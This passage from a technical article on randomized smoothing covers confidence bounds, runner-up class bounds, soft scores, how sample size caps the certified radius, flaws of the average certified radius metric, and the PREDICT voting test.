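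### Unanimous votes and infinite radii

Except at near-unanimous counts, the gain is tiny. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes, one extra vote would raise the radius by less than 0.0004σ. With unanimous votes there is no next count to move towards, and the equation becomes w·pⁿ = α. Its solution is

L = (α/w)^(1/n) when w is above α, and L = 1 otherwise.

The table gives the result for 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001. Because w is uniform, w is also the probability of drawing a value at least as favourable.

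| w | Radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.81σ |
| 0.5 | 3.84σ |
| 0.1 | 3.91σ |
| 0.01 | 4.07σ |
| 0.002 | 4.35σ |
| 0.001 or less | infinite |

The median draw adds about 0.03σ, as much as 11 percent more votes would add to the ordinary bound. Voráček compares the two bounds on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and σ = 0.12. The difference is greatest at high values of p, and he uses it to explain why published certified accuracy curves drop sharply at the end. With the ordinary bound, no radius can exceed the one for unanimous votes, so the curve falls to zero at that radius.

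On average, one unanimous input in a thousand receives an infinite radius. The guarantee permits errors at that rate, but anyone reading such a certificate can see that it is almost certainly wrong, because it would mean that no change to the image, even replacing it with a picture of something else, could alter the prediction. A single such draw would also make the average certified radius over a test set infinite.

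Statisticians have objected to randomized bounds for decades. Kabaila lists two standard complaints: two scientists with the same data will report different intervals, and the result depends on a number unrelated to the problem. He adds that many statisticians think conclusions should take the value of w into account once it is known, which leads back to a bound without randomization. The infinite radius illustrates this last objection, since a user who sees that w was 0.0005 already knows not to trust the result.

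The first complaint is weaker in smoothing, because two people who certify the same image already use different noise and get slightly different radii. Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, points out that more computing can make the randomness of ordinary simulation methods as small as one likes, whereas a randomized interval for a fixed sample size always keeps some. For Stevens's two-sided interval, the random draw can move the upper end by 23 percent of the expected length after 2 successes in 10 trials, but by only 4.5 percent after 40 in 200. A smoothing user can sample more votes, so the effect on L can become very small. For unanimous votes, though, the possible radii extend to infinity at every n.

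Neither of these two ways to avoid the separate draw improves the bound for unanimous votes while keeping the guarantee. Kabaila and Thulin both discuss taking w from the order in which successes and failures occurred. Unanimous votes have only one possible order, so this method returns the ordinary bound in the case where randomization would make a difference. Another option is to fix w at 0.5, which gives the mid-p interval. This always yields 3.84σ for 100,000 unanimous votes, but the guarantee no longer holds. If the true p were just below this bound, the votes would be unanimous, and the bound too high, with probability nearly 2α.

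The draw also lets a user cheat. Drawing w ten times and keeping the smallest value raises the failure probability at high p from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. As a remedy, Kabaila suggests a public website that issues each random number and permanently records who requested it and for which project. In smoothing, publishing a fixed random seed before certification would serve the same purpose. The user can avoid infinite radii by setting a maximum radius in advance, since reporting a smaller radius than the bound allows is always safe.

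Ordinary Clopper–Pearson is the better default for published radii because it is only slightly more conservative than the randomized bound and always gives the same answer for the same votes. The randomized bound is more suitable when a program only has to decide whether an input is robust at a preset radius, because the output then contains no infinite radii. Suppose the target is 3.83σ and f always returns the same class. With 100,000 votes, the ordinary bound never certifies the input, while the randomized bound certifies it about 61 percent of the time. With 8 percent more votes, the ordinary bound would always certify it.

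## Bounding the runner-up class and using soft scores

CERTIFY sets p_B = 1 − p_A, which treats all the other classes as a single runner-up and gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). When p_B covers only the actual runner-up class, the full formula gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Suppose f returns the top class with probability 0.45, one rival with probability 0.15, and eight other classes with probability 0.05 each. The top class is at least three times as likely as any other, but the merged formula gives no certificate, however many samples the user draws, because Φ⁻¹(0.45) is negative. The two-class radius is (σ/2)(−0.126 + 1.036), or 0.46σ. At that distance, the worst possible perturbation would bring the probabilities of the top class and the rival to 0.28 each.

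The next table assumes that four other classes share the remaining probability equally.

| p_A | p_B | Merged radius | Two-class radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.1375 | none | 0.48σ |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25σ | 0.77σ |
| 0.90 | 0.025 | 1.28σ | 1.62σ |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 2.33σ | 2.57σ |

The merged radius is smallest relative to the two-class radius when p_A is small. The ratio is a third at p_A = 0.6 and about nine tenths at p_A = 0.99.

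### Two bounds from one sample

The two-class radius needs a lower bound L on p_A and an upper bound U on p_B that hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The simplest way is to let each bound fail with probability α/2. L is the Clopper–Pearson bound from the top class's votes. U comes from inverting the other tail of the binomial: it is the largest p at which a count as low as the observed one still has probability α/2. For a class with k of n votes,

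U = Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k).

If L exceeds U, the procedure returns the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(U)). Otherwise it abstains. The top class no longer needs more than half the votes.

Voráček points out that U can be computed from the second most observed class, even though the true runner-up B is unknown. B is fixed by f, x and σ, so the upper bound from B's own votes falls below p_B with probability at most α/2. U rises with the vote count, so if another rival has more votes than B, using that rival's count can only raise U, and the bound stays valid. The argument needs a valid upper bound only for B, so it does not depend on the number of classes.

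Bounding the runner-up class requires using the selection sample to fix the guess ĉ in advance. The runner-up, B, is then the most likely class other than ĉ. If ĉ is wrong, B is the real top class, and the lower bound L on ĉ's probability can exceed the upper bound U on B's probability only if at least one of the two bounds fails.

Suppose the 100,000 votes in the example fall in exactly the stated shares and α = 0.001. Then L is 0.445 and U is 0.154, which gives a certified radius of 0.44σ, close to the 0.46σ given by the true probabilities.

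The user can also keep the merged bound as a fallback. Cohen and colleagues observe that 1 − L can replace any larger upper bound on p_B. This uses none of α, because 1 − L is a valid upper bound whenever L is a valid lower bound. With the fallback, the only disadvantage of the two-class method is that it computes L at α/2 instead of α, which reduces the radius by just 0.02σ when all 100,000 votes agree.

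Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. The average certified radius was 0.50 with the merged bound and 0.61 with the two-class bound, an increase of 22 percent with no extra forward passes. He also varied the fraction of α assigned to each bound and found no significant effect, so an equal split is a reasonable default.

### When one rival takes the remaining votes

Cohen and colleagues chose the merged bound because they had observed that the remaining votes typically go to a single runner-up. They did not say at which noise levels they observed this.

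Later results suggest that the better choice depends on σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with σ from 0.12 to 1 and on ImageNet with σ from 0.25 to 1. The merged bound generally did better at low noise, where the votes were concentrated on few classes, while separate bounds for each class did better at high noise, where the votes were more spread out. Cohen and colleagues' reason is therefore sound towards the lower end of this range and weak at σ = 1, where Voráček measured the 22 percent gain. The σ at which separate bounds become better presumably varies with the network and the dataset, since σ matters only through its effect on the votes.

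The merged bound's advantage at low noise comes partly from how *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* divides α. Its standard method gives each of the c classes a failure probability of α/c. With the paper's 10,000 estimation samples and α = 0.001, unanimous votes give a radius of 3.20σ under the merged bound. Under the standard method on ImageNet, where each class gets α/1,000, the same votes give 2.99σ. An α/2 split would give 3.17σ.

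### Dividing α among groups of classes

To make the α/c correction less costly, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* groups the classes before the estimation sample:

1. Draw 100 selection votes. Give the leading class and the second class a group each, and put all the others into one remainder group.
2. While the remainder group has more votes than the second class, move its largest class into a group of its own.
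3. Draw the estimation sample, and bound each group's probability with a failure probability of α/c*, where c* is the number of groups.
4. Use the leading class's lower bound and the highest upper bound among the other groups to compute the two-class radius.

If the selection votes matched the shares in the example, step 2 would move five of the eight small classes out of the remainder group. The three left in it would have a combined share of 0.15, equal to that of the second class, and there would be eight groups in all. With 10,000 estimation votes in the same shares, the radius would be about 0.40σ, compared with 0.39σ if α were divided among 1,000 classes.

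In the paper's experiments, c* was typically between 3 and 5. The grouped method came close to the merged bound at low noise and to the separate class bounds at high noise, and it beat both in some intermediate cases. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, where dividing α by 1,000 is most wasteful.

The paper rejects the α/2 split as an error and gives a counterexample, a simple multinomial distribution for which intervals at α/2 do not have the required coverage. The objection is valid in the paper's setting, where the same votes determine which class leads and how high its bound is. If many classes are nearly tied, an interval at α/2 for the leader can fail with probability greater than α/2.

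However, the grouped method picks the leading class from a separate selection sample, so Voráček's argument applies and α/2 is valid without grouping. In the example, this gives 0.41σ. The difference is small, but the α/2 method is also simpler.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* computes both kinds of upper bound and takes the smaller. Its classifiers may reject some noisy copies, and 1 − L would count these as votes for a rival, so the algorithm instead bounds the combined probability of the top class and rejection from below and subtracts that bound from 1. It allocates a third of α to this bound and a third to L, and divides the rest equally among separate bounds for the rivals. The paper notes that neither kind of upper bound is always better, because they use α differently. Dividing the last third among the rivals is unnecessary, though, since the algorithm also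 picks its top class from a separate sample.

Liang tries to avoid splitting α by computing a single bound on Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) from the votes. The CIFAR-10 results are hard to accept because certified accuracy stays at exactly 53.8 percent for all reported thresholds from 3.0 to 4.5, while under the standard bounds it is zero from 3.0 onwards. Even unanimous votes from a finite sample support only a limited radius, so certified accuracy under a valid bound should also fall to zero soon after it does under the standard bounds.

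### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

Most networks compute a score between 0 and 1 for every class, with the scores adding up to 1, and return the class with the highest score. Counting votes discards these scores. The alternative is to average each class's score over the noise and return the class with the highest average. This defines a different smoothed classifier, which can return a different class from g for the same input.

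The robustness theorem still applies with soft scores. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result showing that if a function h has values between 0 and 1, and ĥ is its average under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Both radius formulas therefore hold with average scores in place of p_A and p_B.

Soft scores are not binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to them. The usual replacements are the empirical Bernstein bound and betting bounds. A betting bound rules out a candidate average once a gambler betting against it would have won enough money.

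These bounds are tighter when the scores have low variance. A vote with probability m has variance m(1 − m), the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with average m, and scores usually vary less. At α = 0.001, the empirical Bernstein bound is about 3.90√(V/n) + 17.7/n below the observed average, where V is the variance of the scores. For votes with the same average, the Clopper–Pearson bound is roughly 3.09√(m(1 − m)/n) below it. Scores can therefore give the higher bound only if V is below about 63 percent of m(1 − m) and n is large enough to make the 17.7/n term small.

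Suppose the top class scores 0.95 on 90 percent of noisy copies and 0.45 on the rest, where it loses to a single rival. Its vote share and average score are both 0.9, and either gives a radius of 1.28σ. The variance of the scores is a quarter of the variance of the votes. The table shows the radius if the sample matches these proportions.

| n | Votes, Clopper–Pearson | Scores, empirical Bernstein |
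|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76σ | 0.42σ |
| 1,000 | 1.11σ | 1.10σ |
| 10,000 | 1.23σ | 1.24σ |
| 100,000 | 1.26σ | 1.27σ |

Even with a quarter of the variance of hard votes, soft scores need more than 1,000 samples to give an equally tight bound, and by then there is little left to gain. Betting bounds are tighter than empirical Bernstein bounds and should help most in small samples.

A difference between the average score and the vote share usually affects the certified radius more than the variance of the scores does. If the top class always scores 0.6, it wins every vote, and 100,000 votes certify a radius of 3.81σ. Its average score supports only 0.25σ against a single rival, even though the scores have no variance. If the top class scores 0.95 on 60 percent of the noisy copies and 0.45 on the rest, its vote share of 0.6 supports 0.25σ, while its average score of 0.75 supports 0.67σ. Scores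 are therefore better when the top class wins by wide margins and loses by narrow ones.

The user can make the scores softer or harder by changing how they are computed from the network's raw outputs. Liang divides the raw outputs by a number called the temperature. A temperature near 0 turns the scores into votes, and a high temperature makes them nearly equal. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) connects the variance to the base classifier's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance, and to its margin, the lead of the top class. The paper proposes a new way to convert raw outputs to scores that balances the three. Training with noise also makes the scores smoother. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* estimates a local Lipschitz constant of 235 for a 110-layer network trained without noise and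 3.8 for one trained with noise at σ = 1.

Scores also remove the need to split α. For each noisy copy, Liang subtracts the highest rival score from the top class's score, then puts a single confidence bound on the average of these leads. This is safe because the average of the highest rival scores is at least as large as any one rival's average. An average lead of d guarantees a radius of σΦ⁻¹((1 + d)/2), which is 0.67σ when d is 0.5.

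On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with a betting bound, the single interval raised the share of images certified at a lead of 0.5 from 15.7 to 17.3 percent with 100 samples, and from 32.2 to 32.9 percent with 500. This gain shrinks as n grows, as does the loss from splitting α.

Liang's other method for scores applies Φ⁻¹ to each score and then averages the results. Its larger reported gains are unreliable because the theorem requires Φ⁻¹ of the average score, which can be much lower. For example, if the top class's score alternates between 0.5 and 0.99, the average of 0.745 supports a radius of 0.66σ against a single rival, but averaging the two values of Φ⁻¹ would give 1.16σ. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with a truncated series, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't rule it out.

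Another option is to record only whether a label's score on each noisy copy reaches a threshold chosen by the user. The results are binary, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. The scores also don't have to lie in a fixed range, as they do for Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses this approach for conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The method gave small label sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 samples per input, whereas earlier methods based on average scores needed about 10,000. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski attribute part of the improvement to the tighter binomial bound.

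## How the number of samples caps the certified radius

Even when f returns the same class on all n noisy copies, the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. The limit applies to soft scores as well as hard votes, and the randomized bound typically raises it by only about 0.03σ.

### The most favourable case

Suppose f returns the same class for every possible input. Then p_A is exactly 1 and g never changes its answer, so the true radius is infinite. The n estimation votes always agree, the lower confidence bound L is α^(1/n), and CERTIFY returns

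R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

Unanimous votes give the largest radius that n votes can certify, because they give the highest lower bound L. Cohen and colleagues derive the cap this way and describe α^(1/n) as the tightest lower bound they know of for unanimous votes. No deterministic rule can give a tighter one. Bounding the runner-up's probability separately does not raise the cap, because a class with no votes could still have a probability of about ln(1/α)/n.

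The cap grows slowly with n. Since α^(1/n) = e^(−ln(1/α)/n), the gap 1 − α^(1/n) is about ln(1/α)/n. The cap is the point, t standard deviations from the mean, beyond which a normal variable falls with this probability. For large t, that probability is about e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives

t² ≈ 2 ln n − 2 ln ln(1/α) − 2 ln t − ln 2π.

The first term eventually dominates, so the cap grows like σ√(2 ln n). This formula describes the growth rate but is a poor estimate of the cap. For n = 100,000, it gives 4.80σ, while the cap is 3.81σ. The table gives exact values for α = 0.001.

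| n | 1 − L | Cap | Gain over the row above | Cap at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.067 | 1.50σ | | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 2.46σ | 0.96σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.00069 | 3.20σ | 0.74σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.000069 | 3.81σ | 0.61σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000069 | 4.35σ | 0.54σ | 2.17 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00000069 | 4.83σ | 0.48σ | 2.41 |

Each row takes ten times as many forward passes as the one above, but the radius grows by less each time. Solving the formula for n gives ln α / ln Φ(r/σ), the smallest number of samples that can certify a radius r. A radius of σ takes 40 unanimous votes, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes 5,114, 4σ takes about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues say that 4σ requires roughly 100,000 samples, which is the right order of magnitude but less than half the number the formula gives. At the speed they report for ImageNet, 110 seconds per 100,000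 samples, certifying a radius of 5σ would take more than seven hours per image.

Changing α has little effect on the cap. Replacing α with α² has the same effect as halving n, because (α²)^(1/n) = α^(2/n). With 100,000 votes, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore lowers the cap by less than 0.2σ, and relaxing it to one in a hundred raises the cap to 3.91σ.

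An input rarely reaches the cap unless its true radius is well above it. If the true radius equals the cap, p_A is α^(1/n), and all n votes agree with probability α, or once in a thousand runs at α = 0.001. An input needs a true radius of about 4.35σ to get 100,000 unanimous votes half the time.

With small samples, the cap can also limit the certified radius of typical inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses 200 votes, which caps the radius at 1.83σ, or 0.456 at the paper's lowest noise level, σ = 0.25. The paper reports median radii of about 0.45 or more on two of its three datasets. A single vote for another class would reduce the radius to 0.42 at that noise level, so all 200 votes must have agreed on the median input, whose true radius could be much larger.

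### Why accuracy curves drop suddenly to zero

Papers on smoothing usually plot certified accuracy against the radius. The curve falls gradually and then drops straight to zero at the cap. The height of the drop is the share of test images that f labels correctly on every noisy copy in the sample.

Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the drop at four noise levels, all with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. Every zero in the table is at a radius beyond the cap for its row.

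| σ | Cap | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the paper reports certified accuracy of 29 percent at a radius of 1.5 and 0 percent at 2.0, and the cap of 1.91 again lies between the two radii. However, a summary table near the start lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, with a certified accuracy of 19 percent. That is impossible because 2.0 exceeds the cap. The full results in the appendix show that the 19 percent belongs to σ = 1, so the standard accuracy listed beside it should be 44 percent instead of 57.

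Better training cannot shift the drop in certified accuracy to a larger radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of training the same 110-layer network for CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.75, certified accuracy ranges from 4.8 percent for the simplest method to 23.0 percent for the strongest. At a radius of 2.0, it is zero for all seven. These zeros don't measure the networks' robustness at that distance, since a network that classified every noisy sample correctly would also score zero.

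### Radius lost below the cap

Most inputs get some dissenting votes, and for them sampling error reduces the radius before the cap matters. Seferis and colleagues approximate the expected radius as

σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)),

where z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level. To see how the loss depends on p_A, multiply the gap z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) by the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_A, which is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. The radius lost is then about

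zσ√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

As p_A approaches 1, the numerator and denominator both shrink, but the density in the denominator shrinks faster, so the loss in certified radius grows. With 100,000 votes, the loss is about 0.012σ at p_A = 0.6, 0.036σ at 0.99 and 0.09σ at 0.999.

The next table uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound with α = 0.001. It shows the radius when the vote share is as close to p_A as a whole number of votes allows.

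| p_A | True radius | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | none | 0.13σ | 0.21σ | 0.24σ |
| 0.84 | 0.99σ | 0.52σ | 0.85σ | 0.95σ | 0.98σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.35σ | 1.98σ | 2.21σ | 2.29σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 1.50σ | 2.36σ | 2.82σ | 3.00σ |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 1.50σ | 2.46σ | 3.11σ | 3.49σ |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes adds only 0.03σ to the certified radius when p_A is 0.6 or 0.84, but 0.38σ when p_A is 0.9999. The extra 90,000 votes, nine tenths of the usual computation, therefore make almost no difference to the radius of an ordinary input. They mainly increase the radius for inputs on which f is almost never wrong.

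When the user needs a particular radius, extra samples also help inputs whose p_A is just high enough to qualify. Certifying a radius of σ requires L to reach 0.841. An input with p_A = 0.9 has an even chance of reaching this threshold with about 350 samples, while one with p_A = 0.85 needs about 17,000. If p_A is below 0.841, more samples cannot help, and a certificate at this radius would be an error.

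Certified accuracy usually changes little with n because, at a given radius, sampling error excludes only inputs with p_A in a narrow band just above the required value. Seferis and colleagues note that this band is at most z/(2√n) wide. If p_A were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the average loss would be at most z/√n, or about 1 percentage point for 100,000 votes and 10 points for 1,000. This estimate fails near the cap because real networks give many images a p_A very close to 1. In Sun and colleagues' strongest result at σ = 0.5, 23 percent of all test images have a lower bound L above 0.9997. A small change in L affects many images in that range, and a larger sample could certify many of them at radii where accuracy is now zero.

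Seferis and colleagues derive a rule for the average radius over a dataset. If p_A is above 0.8 for nearly all inputs, n samples give about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the average radius that unlimited sampling would give. With their two-sided z of 3.29, the loss is about 17 percent for 1,000 samples and 5 percent for 10,000. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend the rule to inputs with p_A above 0.7 and find that it agrees well with their measurements on a model that answers questions about images.

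The rule depends on the relative loss being nearly the same for all inputs. It sets the coefficient at 1.64. The formula for the radius lost gives a coefficient between 1.3 and 1.7 for p_A from 0.8 to 0.99, but 2.5 at 0.7 and 3.0 at 0.999, so the rule underestimates the loss when p_A is low or very high.

### Raising the noise level

The cap is proportional to σ, so doubling σ doubles the cap without extra samples. Doubling it from 3.81σ to 7.62σ by sampling alone would take more than 500 trillion forward passes per image. In practice, a user who wants large certificates has to raise σ.

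Raising σ lowers accuracy, because f has to classify noisier images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the share of images classified correctly falls from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 57 percent at 0.5 and 44 percent at 1. Certified accuracy at small radii also falls, and at a radius of 0.5 it is 49, 46 and 38 percent for the same three values of σ. The user also has to retrain f with the new σ, since certified accuracy was lower when the training noise differed from the noise used for certification.

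A higher σ can look better only because of the cap. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 beats σ = 1 at every radius the paper lists up to 1.5, where their certified accuracies are 29 and 26 percent. At 2.0, σ = 0.5 drops to zero and σ = 1 has 19 percent, but with a larger sample σ = 0.5 might have kept its lead a little further. On CIFAR-10, though, the higher noise level has a real advantage, because σ = 1 already leads by 14 percent to 8 at a radius of 1.5, which is below the 1.91 cap for σ = 0.5.

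Higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show this with an image that has twice as many pixels in each direction. If f first averages every block of four pixels, the noise in each average has half its original standard deviation. The user can therefore double σ and get the same votes as on the smaller image, with twice the certified radius. But the doubled radius covers only the same visible change as before, because that change now affects four times as many pixels, which doubles its Euclidean length.

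### Average certified radius

Many papers compare smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set, counting zero for each image that the procedure misclassifies or abstains on. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general smoothing methods from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the network and claimed the best results to date. Eight of those ten reported the average radius, and seven of the eight had not improved certified accuracy at every radius.

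Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Suppose a classifier f always returns the most common of K classes. At least 1/K of the test images belong to that class, and each gets the maximum radius R_max, so the average is at least R_max/K. R_max grows without limit as n increases, so the average does too. The average exceeds any given value M when n is greater than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the error does not affect the theorem.

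This result is less alarming at realistic sample sizes because the cap grows slowly. With ten equally common classes and 100,000 samples, the constant classifier has an average certified radius of 0.38σ, or 0.19 at σ = 0.5. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise averages 0.56 in the paper's experiments. To match it at the same σ, the constant classifier would need more than 10²⁹ samples per image. Raising σ would be much easier, because noise never changes a constant classifier's output. At σ = 3 it would average 1.14, more than any trained network in the paper's CIFAR-10 results, so comparing averages across noise levels is especially risky.

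With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input, using two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| n | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples n grows. Beyond n = 200, the constant classifier stays ahead, even though it is wrong on half the inputs and the other classifier is right on all of them.

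The average favours the constant classifier because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1. With 100,000 samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. A training method can therefore increase the average by concentrating on images that f already classifies reliably and neglecting the rest. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high average but never learns certain faces.

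Existing training methods show this pattern. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the best earlier method raised the average radius from 0.56 under ordinary noise training to 0.76, but lowered the share of images classified correctly from 68.7 to 62.3 percent. The training gradients, whose size roughly measures each image's influence, also fit the pattern. Images with p_A above 0.5 had less than half the average gradient of harder images under ordinary noise training, but more than four times as much under the best earlier method.

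Sun and colleagues then tried to raise the average deliberately, with three changes to ordinary noise training:

- Partway through training, they discarded the images with low p_A. At σ = 1, only 58 percent of the training set remained.
- They sampled the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger.
- For images that f already classified well, they searched for noise of the same length that would make f fail, and trained on that.

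The combined method had the highest average radius of the seven methods at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it achieved 85 to 97 percent of the improvement that the best earlier methods made over ordinary noise training.

The average radius can increase without reducing accuracy on hard images. At σ = 0.5, the first two changes raised the average from 0.56 to 0.67, left the share of correct classifications almost unchanged at 68.5 percent, and improved certified accuracy at every larger radius in the table. Adding the third change raised the average to 0.76 but reduced correct classifications to 59.3 percent. Because the average radius rose in both steps, it cannot be used to tell a nearly uniform improvement from a trade-off.

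When n and α are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the best σ for each. To compare methods across sample sizes, they suggest publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large sample such as 100,000. Readers can then calculate the expected certified accuracy for a smaller sample without running the network. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81. In one of their CIFAR-10 models, 31.6 percent of images reach that value, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6 percent.

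Under this proposal, one model is better than another only if it has at least as many images above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs of models then have no clear winner, so the comparison is less convenient than a single number but more accurate. The distribution is also less reliable for predicting results at larger sample sizes. After 100,000 unanimous votes, p_A might be 0.99999 or exactly 1, and these would give very different radii with 100 million samples. Cohen and colleagues' earlier projections for larger samples have the same weakness because they assume the vote shares would not change.

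Seferis, Wu and colleagues still use the average radius to measure how much one model's certified radius shrinks with fewer samples, which avoids the problem of ranking different models.

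## The voting test that decides between a prediction and abstention

Users who need a class but no radius can replace CERTIFY with a simpler procedure that Cohen and colleagues call PREDICT. It takes the same inputs, except that it uses only one sample size, n.

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes for every class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
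3. Calculate how often a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give a split at least as uneven as n_A to n_B, in either direction. This is the two-sided p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the class with n_A votes. Otherwise abstain.

PREDICT uses the same sample to pick the top two classes and to compare their vote counts, n_A and n_B. It ignores votes for all other classes. If n_A is larger than n_B, the p-value is 2P(K ≥ n_A), where K is the number of heads in n_A + n_B fair coin tosses. If the top two classes tie, the p-value is 1 and PREDICT abstains.

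### How large a lead the winner needs

If 100 votes all go to two classes and α = 0.001, the classifier abstains unless the leading class gets at least 67 votes. A split of 67 to 33 has a p-value of 0.0009, and 66 to 34 has 0.0018. If the votes are unanimous, the minimum is 11, because 2 × (1/2)¹¹ is just under 0.001.

| Votes for the top two classes | Votes the winner needs | Share |
|---|---|---|
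| 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 50 | 37 | 74% |
| 100 | 67 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 553 | 55.3% |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 51.7% |

For large counts, the winner has to lead by about 3.29√m votes, where 3.29 is the normal quantile for a two-sided test at α = 0.001. The expected lead is n(p_A − p_B), and the expected value of m is n(p_A + p_B). An input therefore has about an even chance of getting a prediction when

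n = 10.8(p_A + p_B)/(p_A − p_B)².

With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.15, this is about 72 forward passes. With 0.51 and 0.49, it is about 27,000.

The required lead depends on m, not on n, so PREDICT can return a class with a small share of the total votes. If the leader has 30 of 100 votes, the runner-up has 8, and the other 62 are spread thinly over many classes, the p-value is 0.0005 and PREDICT returns the leader. CERTIFY would abstain on the same votes because it requires the top class to beat all the others together. In the earlier example, where the top class has probability 0.45 and its closest rival has 0.15, CERTIFY also gives no certificate, but a typical vote of 45 to 15 gives a p-value of 0.0001 in PREDICT.

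Bounding the runner-up's probability separately removes the need for a majority, but the radius still depends on the values of p_A and p_B, not only on which is larger. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 support a radius of 0.34σ, but 0.02 and 0.01, which have the same ratio, support only 0.14σ.

### Why one comparison is enough for a thousand classes

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, any of which could get the most votes by luck. The Bonferroni correction, the usual remedy for multiple comparisons, would divide α by 999 because the top class has 999 rivals. If 100 votes were split between two classes, the winner would then need 75 votes to pass the test instead of 67.

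Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved that no such correction is necessary. In an experiment that compares several groups, they call the group with the highest observed count the winner. Their theorem allows the user to declare that the winner also has the highest true probability whenever an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up rejects a tie at level α. This declaration is false with probability at most α, however many groups there are. The theorem covers votes among classes and many other kinds of data, such as patient outcomes under competing treatments.

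Their main example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans before the 2016 presidential caucuses. The published percentages, treated as raw votes, give Donald Trump 276, Ted Cruz 214 and Marco Rubio 151, with ten other answers further behind. If Trump and Cruz had equal support, Trump's share of their combined 490 votes would behave like the number of heads in 490 fair coin tosses. The two-sided p-value is 0.006, so at α = 0.05 one can conclude that Trump had the most support in the sampled population. PREDICT, at α = 0.001, would abstain on the same counts.

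Cruz won the caucuses, with 27.6 percent to Trump's 24.3. The test accounts for chance in who gets sampled, but not for differences between poll respondents and actual voters. PREDICT doesn't have this problem, because it draws its noise from the same distribution that defines g.

### How the proof works

The proof first splits the error according to which class wins the vote. Exactly one class wins each vote, if a random draw breaks any ties. If each wrong class passes the test with probability at most α given that it wins, then the total chance of a false declaration is at most α times the chance that a wrong class wins. This is at most α, regardless of the number of classes.

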